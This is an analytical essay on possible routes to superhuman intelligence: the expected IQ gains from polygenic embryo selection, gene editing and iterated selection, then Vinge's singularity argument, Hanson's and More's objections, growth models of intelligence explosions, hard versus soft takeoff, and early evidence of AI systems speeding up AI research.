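During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and usually transfer one embryo to the womb. The laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, a prediction of a trait made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence. They are selecting among children they might have had anyway, without changing any embryo's DNA.

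The likely gain depends on how much the embryos differ and how well the score detects the differences. Let R² be the share of the variance in IQ that the score predicts across the population. The predicted IQs then have a variance of R² × 15². About half of this variance lies between families and half between siblings, who each inherit a random half of each parent's DNA. The predictions for one couple's embryos therefore have a standard deviation of 15 × √(R²/2), and the gain over picking an embryo at random is:

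expected gain = (expected maximum of n standard normal draws) × 15 × √(R²/2)

The expected maximum is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. With ten embryos and an R² of 0.10, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 points.

| Share of IQ variance predicted (R²) | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.043 (score available in 2019) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
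| 0.10 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 0.19 (claimed by Nucleus in 2026) | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 0.50 (all additive variance) | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) considered the case in the last row, where geneticists can measure every additive genetic effect, meaning one that simply adds to the others. That gives siblings a standard deviation of 7.5 points and the best of ten embryos an advantage of about 11.5. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used a real score, which predicted 4.3% of the variance in a group of young Greek men. They simulated embryos from these men's genomes and found average gains of about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten. The two papers agree on how selection works, but Shulman and Bostrom calculated the gain from a perfect score, while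 Karavani and colleagues estimated what parents could have achieved in 2019.

Current scores cannot reach the last row because they rely on common variants. According to *The differential effects of common and rare genetic variants on cognitive performance*, twin studies put the heritability of adult cognitive ability at about 0.6, but a large analysis attributed only 0.20 to common variants. That would limit the best of ten to about 7 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an independent cost-benefit analysis, used 0.33 for common variants and arrived at a limit of 9 points. Going further would require measuring the effects of rare variants, which takes far larger studies because few people carry each one.

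Producing a hundred embryos instead of ten raises the gain by only 63%, and a typical IVF cycle yields about five usable ones. That number falls with the mother's age, because about 35% of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when she is 35 and 60% when she is 40.

The formula also assumes that parents are no more alike genetically than strangers, that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as between unrelated people, that every embryo can become a baby, and that the couple selects for only one trait. When these assumptions fail, the gain is usually smaller. For example, couples who select equally for four unrelated traits gain half as much in each as they would by selecting for it alone, because the gain per trait is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of traits.

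Any one family also can't count on the average gain. Karavani and colleagues considered average parents who choose among ten embryos using a score that predicts 15% of the variance in IQ. Their child would have an expected IQ of about 106, but the likely range would be 88 to 125, with a one-in-four chance of an IQ below 100. The researchers also looked at height, which is easier to predict, in 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families.

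### Accuracy within families and across ancestries

Companies now sell embryo selection for intelligence. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* names four that sell polygenic selection: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. Herasight's tests cover IQ, height and longevity (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*), and Nucleus also predicts intelligence.

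A score can predict test results using variants that don't affect the brain but are more common in prosperous regions or families. Such variants don't help parents choose between their embryos, which would all grow up in the same family. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* therefore stresses that companies should test their scores on siblings. Older scores did badly on such tests, and *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence* found that about half of their predictive power came from differences between families.

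Herasight reports a much smaller loss. In *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, Herasight's score predicted 16.4% of the variance on a reasoning test in UK Biobank, a large British health database. Among unrelated people, a difference of one standard deviation in the score was associated with a difference of 0.406 standard deviations on the test. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings the figure was 0.355, so the association was about 88% as strong. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), the later journal paper, added 736 pairs from a second study and found the same proportion. By these figures, the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain 1.54 × √½ × 0.355 × 15, or about 5.8 IQ points. Herasight has not published the details of its algorithm, so outsiders cannot check how much the score predicts.

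Nucleus claims more. In September 2026 its founder, Kian Sadeghi, said its new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), this is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Few couples would have picked the worst embryo without the test, and in its own white paper the company estimates the gain over an average embryo at about 7 points. Nucleus says the score accounts for 19% of the variance in ability between siblings, after an adjustment for errors in the test. Applying the formula to 19% gives 7.1 points, which matches the company's estimate but depends on the 19% being accurate.

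The measurement is harder to judge. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical analysis by a geneticist, used a large study of siblings to estimate that even an ideal score based on common variants would predict only 14% of the variance in IQ within families. Using such a score to choose among ten embryos would gain about 6 points, less than the 8 points by which one person's result typically changes on a retest a month later. Herasight's unadjusted correlation of 0.355 is within this limit, since it corresponds to about 12.6% of the variance. Nucleus's 19% is above the limit, but adjusting for test errors raises any such figure, so the two do not necessarily conflict. A better reason for caution is that Karavani and colleagues expected a gain of 7 points to require genetic data from about ten million people, and Nucleus used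 about 500,000. Better statistics could explain some of the difference, but an independent test would be more convincing than either company's own.

Ancestry is also a problem, because most people in the studies behind these scores are of European descent. The variants in a score are often just located near the ones that affect the trait, and which variants tend to occur together differs between populations. The Karavani team warns in *Questions and answers on our paper* that scores for height and IQ work considerably worse outside European populations. Herasight accepts that accuracy falls steadily with genetic distance from the people studied. The gain is proportional to the square root of R², so a score that kept a quarter of its R² would still deliver half the gain. Nucleus tested its model only on siblings of European ancestry.

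A week before Nucleus launched the model, an American advertising watchdog recommended that the company stop implying its service could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main US professional body for fertility doctors, had called polygenic embryo screening "nascent and unproven" and advised against using it on patients.

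### Editing genes

Gene editing could give a child variants that neither parent has. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a guide molecule to find a chosen stretch of DNA and an enzyme to cut it. The sequence changes when the cell repairs the cut. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Nobody has reported the birth of a child whose embryo was edited to raise intelligence.

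Intelligence is a poor target for embryo editing because it depends on thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect. If each edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of ten points would require 50 correct edits in one embryo. Editing also requires knowing which variants cause differences in intelligence. A variant that is merely near a causal one can help rank embryos for selection, but editing it would do nothing.

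Gene-editing mistakes can be severe. When Michael Zuccaro and colleagues (2020) used CRISPR on human embryos to cut a gene that causes blindness, about half of the embryos lost all or a large part of the chromosome carrying it. Newer methods avoid much of this damage by changing single letters without cutting through both strands of the DNA, but they have not made dozens of simultaneous edits safe. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* that editing many sites at once "may be quite a few years away". His company sells embryo testing, the alternative to editing, but few independent geneticists would call him too pessimistic.

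The law is a further barrier. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none explicitly allowed it. In the United States, Congress has used successive budgets since 2015 to bar the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of this procedure. Two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans in 2025 to develop embryo editing, but both said they wanted to prevent disease. In May of that year, three scientific and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

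### Repeated selection in the laboratory

One round of selection can only draw on the variants that two parents carry. Iterated embryo selection would get around this limit by breeding several generations in the laboratory. Scientists would pick the highest-scoring embryos, take stem cells from them, grow these into eggs and sperm, combine those to make new embryos, and repeat. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with describing the idea in its current form in 2009, and says it could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations.

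Of the biological methods, this one is the most relevant to Vinge's prediction because of how much it could raise intelligence. In a normal distribution, the most intelligent of eight billion people would score about 95 IQ points above the average. A single round worth 7 points would fall far short of that. Five rounds at the theoretical 11.5 points each would add about 58 points, and more rounds might exceed the highest human level if the gains kept adding up.

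The gains from repeated selection probably would not add up so neatly. Each round uses up some of the variation that the next one needs, and geneticists calibrate their scores on ordinary people, so nobody knows whether the predictions would hold for combinations of variants that no one has ever had. IQ scores compare people with one another, so they lose their meaning beyond the range of existing people. Selection has produced large changes in farm animals, but Karavani and colleagues point out that breeding dairy cows and chickens for production and growth also caused serious health problems.

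The method does not exist for people. In 2016, Japanese researchers bred healthy mice from eggs grown entirely in the laboratory, but nobody has reported a human birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells. Karavani and colleagues judged in 2019 that the technology was "not close to implementation for human reproduction". A child produced after several rounds would carry any damage that the cells had accumulated in the laboratory, so the method would have to meet a far higher safety standard than a single cycle of IVF.

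### Objections to selecting for intelligence

Choosing for one trait can change others without the parents' knowledge. Variants associated with higher IQ tend to go with a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders but a higher risk of autism and anorexia. Geneticists also do not fully understand what the scores measure. The Infinitesimal describes a study of UK Biobank in which the direct effects of variants on a person's cognitive ability correlated at −0.588 with the effects associated with the same variants in that person's parents. Taken literally, this would mean that variants that make people more able also tend to make them worse at raising able children. An unknown bias in the data is a more likely explanation, and it could also distort the scores.

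The ethical objections begin with eugenics, the movement that led several governments in the twentieth century to sterilise people by force. No state compels parents to choose an embryo, but Karavani and colleagues note that even voluntary selection raises concerns about fairness, because IVF is expensive, and about what it means to have a child. An enhanced minority might also become the "sinister elite" that worried Vinge. In defence of selection, the philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents have a moral reason to select the child with the best prospects. His argument is much weaker when the benefit is a few uncertain IQ points and the mother must go through IVF to get it.

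As of 2019, most of Europe allowed genetic selection of embryos only to avoid serious disease, and Israel and China did not allow selection for traits. The United States does not regulate which traits parents may select.

### The time it takes to grow up

A child from an embryo selected in 2026 will not do research until about 2046 to 2056. Vinge's window for superhuman intelligence ends in 2030. For embryo selection to help meet that date, today's 25-year-old researchers would have had to be selected in about 2000, long before useful polygenic scores existed. Iterated selection would remove the wait between generations, but the final embryo would still have to grow up and be educated. Shulman and Bostrom expected the largest effects in the second half of the century.

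Even modest gains could matter by then if enough people had them. If an entire generation gained 7 IQ points, the share above 145 would rise about fourfold, from 0.13% to 0.56%, because a small shift in the average makes a large difference at the extremes. Shulman and Bostrom describe human ability as a major input to scientific progress, so such a gain might speed up research considerably. But IVF accounted for only about 2.6% of American births in 2023, and very few of those parents selected for intelligence.

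Some people who fear superhuman AI want this path to come first. In *New Paper*, published in 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, drew attention to iterated selection as relevant to its strategy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has since argued that governments should halt the development of more powerful AI, and that more intelligent people would have a better chance of working out how to build it safely. His argument requires only that more capable researchers could solve the problem, not that anyone become superhuman. But the halt would have to last for decades, because if someone built such an AI in the meantime, the selected children would be too late to help.

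A few supporters have therefore proposed editing the brains of living adults to avoid the wait. Doctors would have to deliver hundreds of different edits to billions of neurons, which no existing method can do. Many of the relevant variants may also act during brain development, in which case changing them in an adult would have little effect.

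## Why superhuman intelligence would speed up progress, and how fast

Children selected for intelligence would need at least twenty years to grow up and start doing research, and any cleverer children they helped to produce would need another twenty. Vinge expected minds made by technology to avoid this delay, and thought the transition might take days or even hours. He gave his reasons in one paragraph of the 1993 essay and a few lines of his 1998 replies to critics.

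### The simulation argument

Vinge argued from the history of life. His reasoning has five steps:

1. Animals can adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works. A new design survives or dies out, so the world itself runs the test.
2. People can imagine the world and try out possibilities in their heads. They solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does.
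3. Technology will allow minds to run such tests, or simulations, at much higher speeds.
4. Progress driven by those minds will therefore be much faster than human progress.
5. One product of this progress will be still more intelligent minds, which will arrive at shorter and shorter intervals.

A species might need thousands of generations to evolve thicker fur, while a person can see that a coat would help and sew one in a day. The first two steps describe this difference and are hard to dispute. The third is a forecast, and the fourth is an analogy. Thinking ahead made humans much faster than evolution, so Vinge expected faster thinking to produce a similar jump. In 1998 he described the speed-up as a "plausible side effect" of superintelligence and his case for it as "mostly by analogy with past progress".

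Vinge's fourth step follows only if we add the premise that the speed of thought limits progress. This premise is roughly true where people already know the rules. A chess program, for example, can test a million moves without a physical board. But a simulation of a new drug is only as accurate as the biology it is based on, and someone has to learn that biology from experiments. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins quickly because it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

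The fifth step does contain a deduction, Good's argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. But it doesn't follow that the machine will finish its design sooner than people finished theirs, because it is attempting something harder. Vinge wrote only that there "seems no reason why" progress should not include better minds on a shorter time scale, and Robin Hanson thought he could give a reason.

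### Hanson's engineer

Hanson accepted that superhuman minds would probably exist one day and that people might find it very difficult to picture the world those minds would make, but he objected to Vinge's timing. He said most people would accept that such changes could happen in a billion years, while Vinge was suggesting that they would happen within a few years.

To show what a rapid explosion requires, Hanson described an engineer whose job is to make itself 1% smarter, over and over. A smarter engineer works faster, and the job never gets harder. Hanson gave no figures, but suppose the first improvement takes a year. The second takes 1/1.01 years, the third 1/1.01² years, and so on. The total for infinitely many improvements is

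1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 1/(1 − 1/1.01) = 101 years.

Since every improvement multiplies the engineer's intelligence by 1.01, its intelligence passes every finite level before the 101 years are up.

Hanson objected that an engineer makes the easiest improvements first. If each improvement is 2% harder than the last, it takes 1.02/1.01 times as long as the one before, or about 1% longer. The engineer never stops improving, but after 101 years it is only about twice as intelligent, and it needs roughly another century to reach three times its starting intelligence. If each improvement is exactly 1% harder, the extra difficulty cancels the extra intelligence. Every step then takes a year, and the engineer is 2.7 times as intelligent after 101 years. A difference of one or two percentage points in how fast the work gets harder therefore determines whether the result is an explosion or a slow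 climb.

A general version of the model is

dI/dt = c I^a

where I is intelligence relative to its starting level, dI/dt is the rate at which it grows, and c sets the initial speed. The exponent a measures how strongly greater intelligence speeds up further improvement, after allowing for the growing difficulty. Hanson's constant task corresponds to a = 2, the task that gets 1% harder to a = 1, and the one that gets 2% harder to a value very close to 0.

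When a is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. When a is exactly 1, growth is exponential, so intelligence increases by the same percentage every year. When a is above 1, intelligence reaches infinity at time 1/(c(a − 1)). The table uses c = 0.01 per year, so intelligence grows by about 1% in the first year in every row.

| Exponent a | After 50 years | After 90 years | After 99 years | After 200 years |
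|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 | infinite |
| 2 | 2.0 | 10 | 100 | infinite since year 100 |

For the first fifty years the five cases look much alike. Someone living through those years, with imperfect measurements, would struggle to tell which one applied. Intelligence also has no natural unit, so the same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another.

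Something such as a shortage of energy or a limit on how intelligent anything can be would stop the growth before it became infinite. Vinge did not believe in the infinity, and the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone working on such models does. An equation with *a* above 1 could still fit a large part of the rise before growth stopped.

### Does the work get harder fast enough?

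Hanson offered several kinds of evidence that it does. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the benefit of each extra year of schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve quickly at a new job and then more slowly. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady pace. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without making chips improve any faster.

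The evidence from chips is the most relevant, because chip designers were already using each generation of computers to design the next. Damien Sullivan described this loop in the email discussion by Finney and colleagues, and doubted that engineers could have built the chips of 1998 without earlier chips. So the feedback Vinge predicted already existed in a weak form, and it produced steady exponential growth. Sullivan saw no reason why removing the remaining human work from the loop should make growth explosive.

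Hanson asked in the same discussion whether anyone had figures on how many people worked on computer hardware. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues later estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at about the same rate only because companies kept hiring more researchers. This supports Hanson's view that the work gets harder, but it raises the question of what would happen if companies could add researchers as easily as they add computers.

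In Yudkowsky's model, people double the speed of computers every two years until the computers equal human researchers and take over the work. The machines' first doubling also takes two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. Hanson replied that doubling the number of hardware researchers would not halve the time to the next improvement. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the model as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a forecast. It left out improvements in the quality of thought, which he expected to make the real process faster.

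Hanson also looked at the economy as a whole. Economic growth had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years without human brains getting faster, and it barely changed during the twentieth century even as computers became vastly faster. He argued that faster thinking lowers the cost of some kinds of work, which gives the world a one-time increase in wealth but does not permanently raise its growth rate.

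Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that the computers of 1998 were too weak to matter much, because they added only a tiny amount to the computing power of the world's brains. Within a few decades, they could have more computing power than all human brains combined. If they were also as good as brains at solving problems, the world's ability to solve problems might grow a million or a billion times. Hanson answered that even then growth would only keep pace with the hardware, with a doubling every two years or so, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. It would still be extraordinary, since the world economy takes about 23 years to double at 3% a year.

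Another explanation for the long history of growth is less favorable to Hanson. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that growth over the past million years had sped up roughly in proportion to population. More people came up with more ideas, which improved technology and so fed more people. This loop explains how growth could accelerate while brains stayed the same. It weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI might restore it, since a company that earns more from AI can use the money to run more copies.

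Ord shows how economists put this into an equation. In a standard model, the rate at which technology improves is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model is slower than exponential. But suppose AI can do research as well as people, and let A be the efficiency of AI software. A fixed stock of computers C then runs the equivalent of C × A researchers. Putting that in place of L gives

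dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and growth is explosive if λ is greater than β.

For example, suppose that AI software becomes twice as efficient, so the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, but these get only 50% more done because some of their work overlaps. If the next doubling of efficiency is 40% harder, it arrives a little sooner than the last one, but if it is 60% harder, it arrives later and the process slows down. This is the same reasoning as in Hanson's example of the engineer, applied to a population instead of an individual. Ord points out that it describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence, because the copies become more numerous but no cleverer. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

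In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argued that supporters of a rapid intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. According to a summary of the paper, part of his case is a finding that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. Transistor counts in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he thinks it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

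This is close to Vinge's own Murphy's Counterpoint, in which the effectiveness of software grows with the logarithm of hardware. But progress could still accelerate under a logarithmic rule. If more effective software also helped engineers improve hardware, so that the annual percentage growth in hardware was proportional to the software's effectiveness, the equation would be dH/dt = k H log H, where H is hardware. Ord uses this equation as his example of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. If H starts at 2 and k is 1, H reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, while the software's effectiveness grows exponentially. Thorstad's findings are therefore evidence against an easy explosion, but he also needs Hanson's point that better designers do not speed up the work in proportion.

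### Max More's objections

In the 1998 exchange, More doubted that superintelligence would come soon after human-level AI, and that it would transform the world within hours, days or weeks of arriving. On the first point, he allowed that a human-level AI could easily be made faster, but argued that a faster mind would still have limited imagination, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and have to wait for experiments. He noted that the scientists who study the mind already have human-level intelligence, and they have not worked out how to make anyone much smarter. He thought great improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

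AI researchers can copy a program a thousand times, change something different in each copy and keep the best. Nobody can do this with a scientist's brain, so human failure to improve human brains is weak evidence about machines. More's argument about experiments is stronger. Someone who improves an AI model has to train and test the new version, which takes computer time however quickly the researcher thinks. Jeff Hawkins, who founded a company that models the brain's cortex, made a related point in the special report by Zorpette and Horgan. He thought intelligence depended largely on experience and training, so a better design would not be enough, and he expected growth to run into limits on matter, energy and time.

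More's second objection was that, outside the laboratory, a superintelligence would need money, equipment and the cooperation of people and companies that moved at their usual pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. More wrote that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity." He thought one or two superintelligences would make little difference to the economy, and that even a large number would speed it up without a sudden break.

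Vinge did not answer this directly. He referred More to his analogy with evolution to explain why he expected a "superfast" transition, and added that a slow one would be much safer and that he hoped for one. He addressed parts of the problem elsewhere in the replies, where he said he thought superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on the people left behind. He also expected new technologies to be so much better, and so easy to install, that owners would abandon even huge investments in old ones.

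That is believable for software, which a company can replace overnight, but much less so for power stations or chip factories, which take years to build. More's two objections also concern different speeds. A superintelligence might improve itself quickly on existing computers while the rest of the economy changed slowly. More would then be right about the economy for a while, and Vinge would still be right that the most capable minds were no longer human.

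### Hard and soft takeoff

In September 1998 Vinge sorted the possibilities into three groups: the Singularity might not happen or might pass unrecognised, it might come in a hard takeoff, or it might come in a soft one. In the discussion by Finney and colleagues, he said that various mechanisms could lead to each result. He thought AI had a high chance of producing a hard takeoff. Intelligence amplification might develop slowly and then become explosive, while Stock's Metaman would probably bring a very gentle takeoff.

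He also ranked the outcomes he would bet on, though he called betting foolish. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff through a dense network of small processors. Second was no Singularity at all, because people never learned to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification and Metaman tied for third. He did not name stand-alone AI in the ranking. Hanson, who had organised the debate to pin down Vinge's claims, then gave up. He complained that Vinge had "dramatic opinions" about how soon and how fast the change would come but was unwilling to defend them. The complaint was fair about speed, since Vinge supported his view in the 1998 exchange only with the analogy.

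In 2005 Vinge wrote that people might disagree about when a soft takeoff began and ended. A hard one might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious warning signs, so it would be more like an earthquake than a change in technology. He found reasons for hope in a soft takeoff and almost none in a hard one. He listed an innocent experiment, a product launch and the climax of an arms race as possible causes of a hard takeoff. His 1998 replies had included a story about such an arms race, in which two countries each believe that the first to reach superintelligence will win permanently. They spy on each other with better and better tools until, in the final hours, both take enormous risks.

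In 2008, Vinge gave his fullest reasons for expecting a hard takeoff, in a passage that appears in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*. He imagined researchers trying variations on a general theory of intelligence until one experiment "finally gets things right" and transforms the world within hours. He based this expectation partly on the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, and partly on the rise of humans, who could change things far faster than other animals.

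In January 2003 the Slammer worm reached most of the vulnerable computers on the Internet in about ten minutes. It was a few hundred bytes long and did nothing except copy itself. Slammer is therefore good evidence that a finished program can spread quickly, but not that a program still in development can quickly become more intelligent. A leading AI model is also vastly larger than Slammer and needs specialised chips, so far fewer machines could run it.

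The rise of humans is a better precedent for a large change than for a fast one. Our species appeared about 300,000 years ago and took up farming only about 12,000 years ago. That was very quick by evolutionary standards, but to get from there to a change within hours, Vinge had to assume that the next speed-up would be far larger than the first. Vinge (2010) was less sure of the comparison and suggested that the Cambrian Explosion might be a closer match. About half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex animals appeared over millions of years. He thought the coming era could bring as much variety in decades, which is closer to a soft takeoff.

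Ord identifies a limit on any takeoff driven by repeated self-improvement. Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time each AI system takes to help build a better one, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years, and even a fixed gain from each would add up without limit. But if every generation takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, however large the gains. Ord therefore expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time.

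Today's leading models take weeks or months to train, so a takeoff of 100 hours could not include even one full generation. It would need either a single very large jump, as in Vinge's story of the lucky experiment, or a way of improving a model without training a new one. The second is plausible, because better instructions, better tools and more time on each problem can all make an existing model more capable within minutes. But nobody has shown that such changes can build on one another for long. A takeoff lasting a year or two fits much more easily with how engineers build AI now.

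### Are AI systems speeding up AI research?

AI already helps improve AI. Ord mentions programs that found better ways to train networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the main calculation in AI, in 2022. Since then, AI systems have begun to write code for their successors and run experiments. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

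In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Both this figure and the one for code come from Anthropic, which sells Claude and, as it acknowledged, used its own models to make the ratings behind the index. Outsiders can reasonably trust the direction of the change more than the exact number.

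Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. This is compatible with the rapid rise in the index. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the remaining 74%, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. Even this calculation overestimates the speedup, because people still spend time supervising the work that Claude leads, and many experiments have to wait for computers. A company's share of AI-written code is an even weaker measure of its speed, since writing code is only one part of research. Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling is also self-reported, though a company eager to impress investors would have little reason to invent it.

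If AI made research 35% faster and the figure stayed there, the result would be a one-off gain of the kind Hanson described, not an explosion. An explosion requires the extra progress to produce AI that speeds up research by more, and by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work. A September 2026 paper led by the economist Tom Cunningham examines the strength of this feedback, which is also the hardest quantity to measure because AI companies have been spending far more on chips and staff at the same time. METR's time horizons rose fifty- to sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which shows that progress was fast, but not how much of it AI contributed.

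Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others published another paper that month. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (September 2026), they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months. The group includes both academic critics of the industry and senior people inside it. The date comes from extending a trend, and assumes the trend will hold for long projects, where the agents of 2026 still often needed a person to step in.

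So far the change looks more like Vinge's soft takeoff than his hard one. He expected a hard takeoff to come without obvious warning, whereas AI companies have for months been publishing figures on the automation of their own research. A sudden acceleration could still come later. For example, in the table's row for a = 2, intelligence takes 90 years to grow tenfold and only nine more to grow tenfold again.

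## Whether the world after superhuman intelligence can be predicted

A rapid takeoff would make forecasting harder, because people would have less time to notice and correct their mistakes. Vinge thought forecasts would fail even if people had plenty of time, because the minds driving the change would be too unlike human ones for people to work out what they would do.

### The opaque wall

Writers of hard science fiction met this problem early because they write specific stories about what technology may do. Vinge wrote in 1993 that they increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Their careful extrapolations kept leading to minds they could not describe. Earlier authors could place these minds millions of years in the future, but by 1993 such minds seemed only decades away. Vinge expected other arts to have the same trouble. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to draw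 anything spectacular once ordinary technology could produce every visible effect, though that worry is about impressing readers rather than predicting the future.

In his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge got around the difficulty of predicting a world with superhuman intelligence by changing physics. The galaxy is divided into zones that limit how intelligent the minds within them can become. In the Slow Zone, technical progress runs out after a few hundred years, and people look back on the present as the "era of failed dreams". Vinge said in 1998 that this setting let him play with different possibilities for superhuman minds.

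A novelist's difficulty is weak evidence that forecasting is impossible. A novel needs characters whose thoughts the reader can follow, but an economist can predict that a higher price will reduce sales without describing individual buyers. Vinge went from the novelist's problem to the much broader claim that "our models must be discarded". In the shorter version of the essay, he wrote "our old models", which allows for new ones.

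### Weak and strong superhumanity

How far the models fail depends on what kind of mind arrives. A weakly superhuman mind thinks as a person does, only faster. In Vinge's example, it runs a million times faster than the people around it, so one of their days would feel to it like about 2,700 years. Vinge guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which would be tens of thousands of years of thinking.

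People would know a good deal about such a mind, since it would have human wants and make human kinds of mistakes, but they could not keep up with its discoveries. In the discussion by Finney and colleagues, Vinge put uploads, which are copies of particular human brains that run on computers, in this class. Speeding up an upload would make it superhuman to the outside world, but it "would not become much greater" within itself.

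Strong superhumanity is a difference in kind. Vinge allowed that the sped-up dog's mind in his example might produce something different if someone cleverly rewired it first. He thought most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak model, and that thinking about the strong one would lead to better guesses about the future.

The features Vinge had in mind concern the boundaries between minds. People exchange information slowly, through speech and writing, but strongly superhuman minds could probably communicate at many different rates, some far higher. They could copy parts of themselves and merge them with parts of others, and a mind could grow to deal with a hard problem, then shrink again.

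Minds that could copy themselves and merge would undermine many models of society, which assume a stable population of separate people. Suppose a worker could become a thousand workers in the morning and merge back into one by evening. An economist could not count the workforce in the usual way, a court might not know whom to punish for a crime that one copy committed, and an election official would not know how many votes to allow. Vinge thought ordinary ideas of good and evil also depended on "isolated, immutable minds" with limited communication between them. He still expected some kind of ethics to apply, perhaps with rules that distinguished one self from another by the bandwidth of the connection between them.

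Even a single mind might become hard to recognise. Vinge argued that a mind that never grew could not live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop. To go on living, it would have to become much greater, and he wondered how much fellow-feeling it could then have for the person it had been.

Michael Lorrey, another participant in the email discussion, objected that the Singularity would always stay in the future. As people became more intelligent, they would see further ahead, so the limit of their understanding would recede like a horizon. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would see it this way, but he compared the change to an embryo growing into a child. Although the child contains everything the embryo was, Vinge thought the change was too large to describe as a moving horizon.

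The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction records the objection that earlier cultures could not have predicted today's networked world either. Vinge's answer applies here too. He thought the human mind had been flexible enough to cope with earlier changes in technology. People who could not have predicted the telephone could still learn to use one. He expected that flexibility to be insufficient for the next change unless people also altered their own minds.

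### Bostrom's three meanings

Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment for the 1998 exchange, and 13 did so. Good and Stent were invited but did not comment. The commenters' most common objection was to Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

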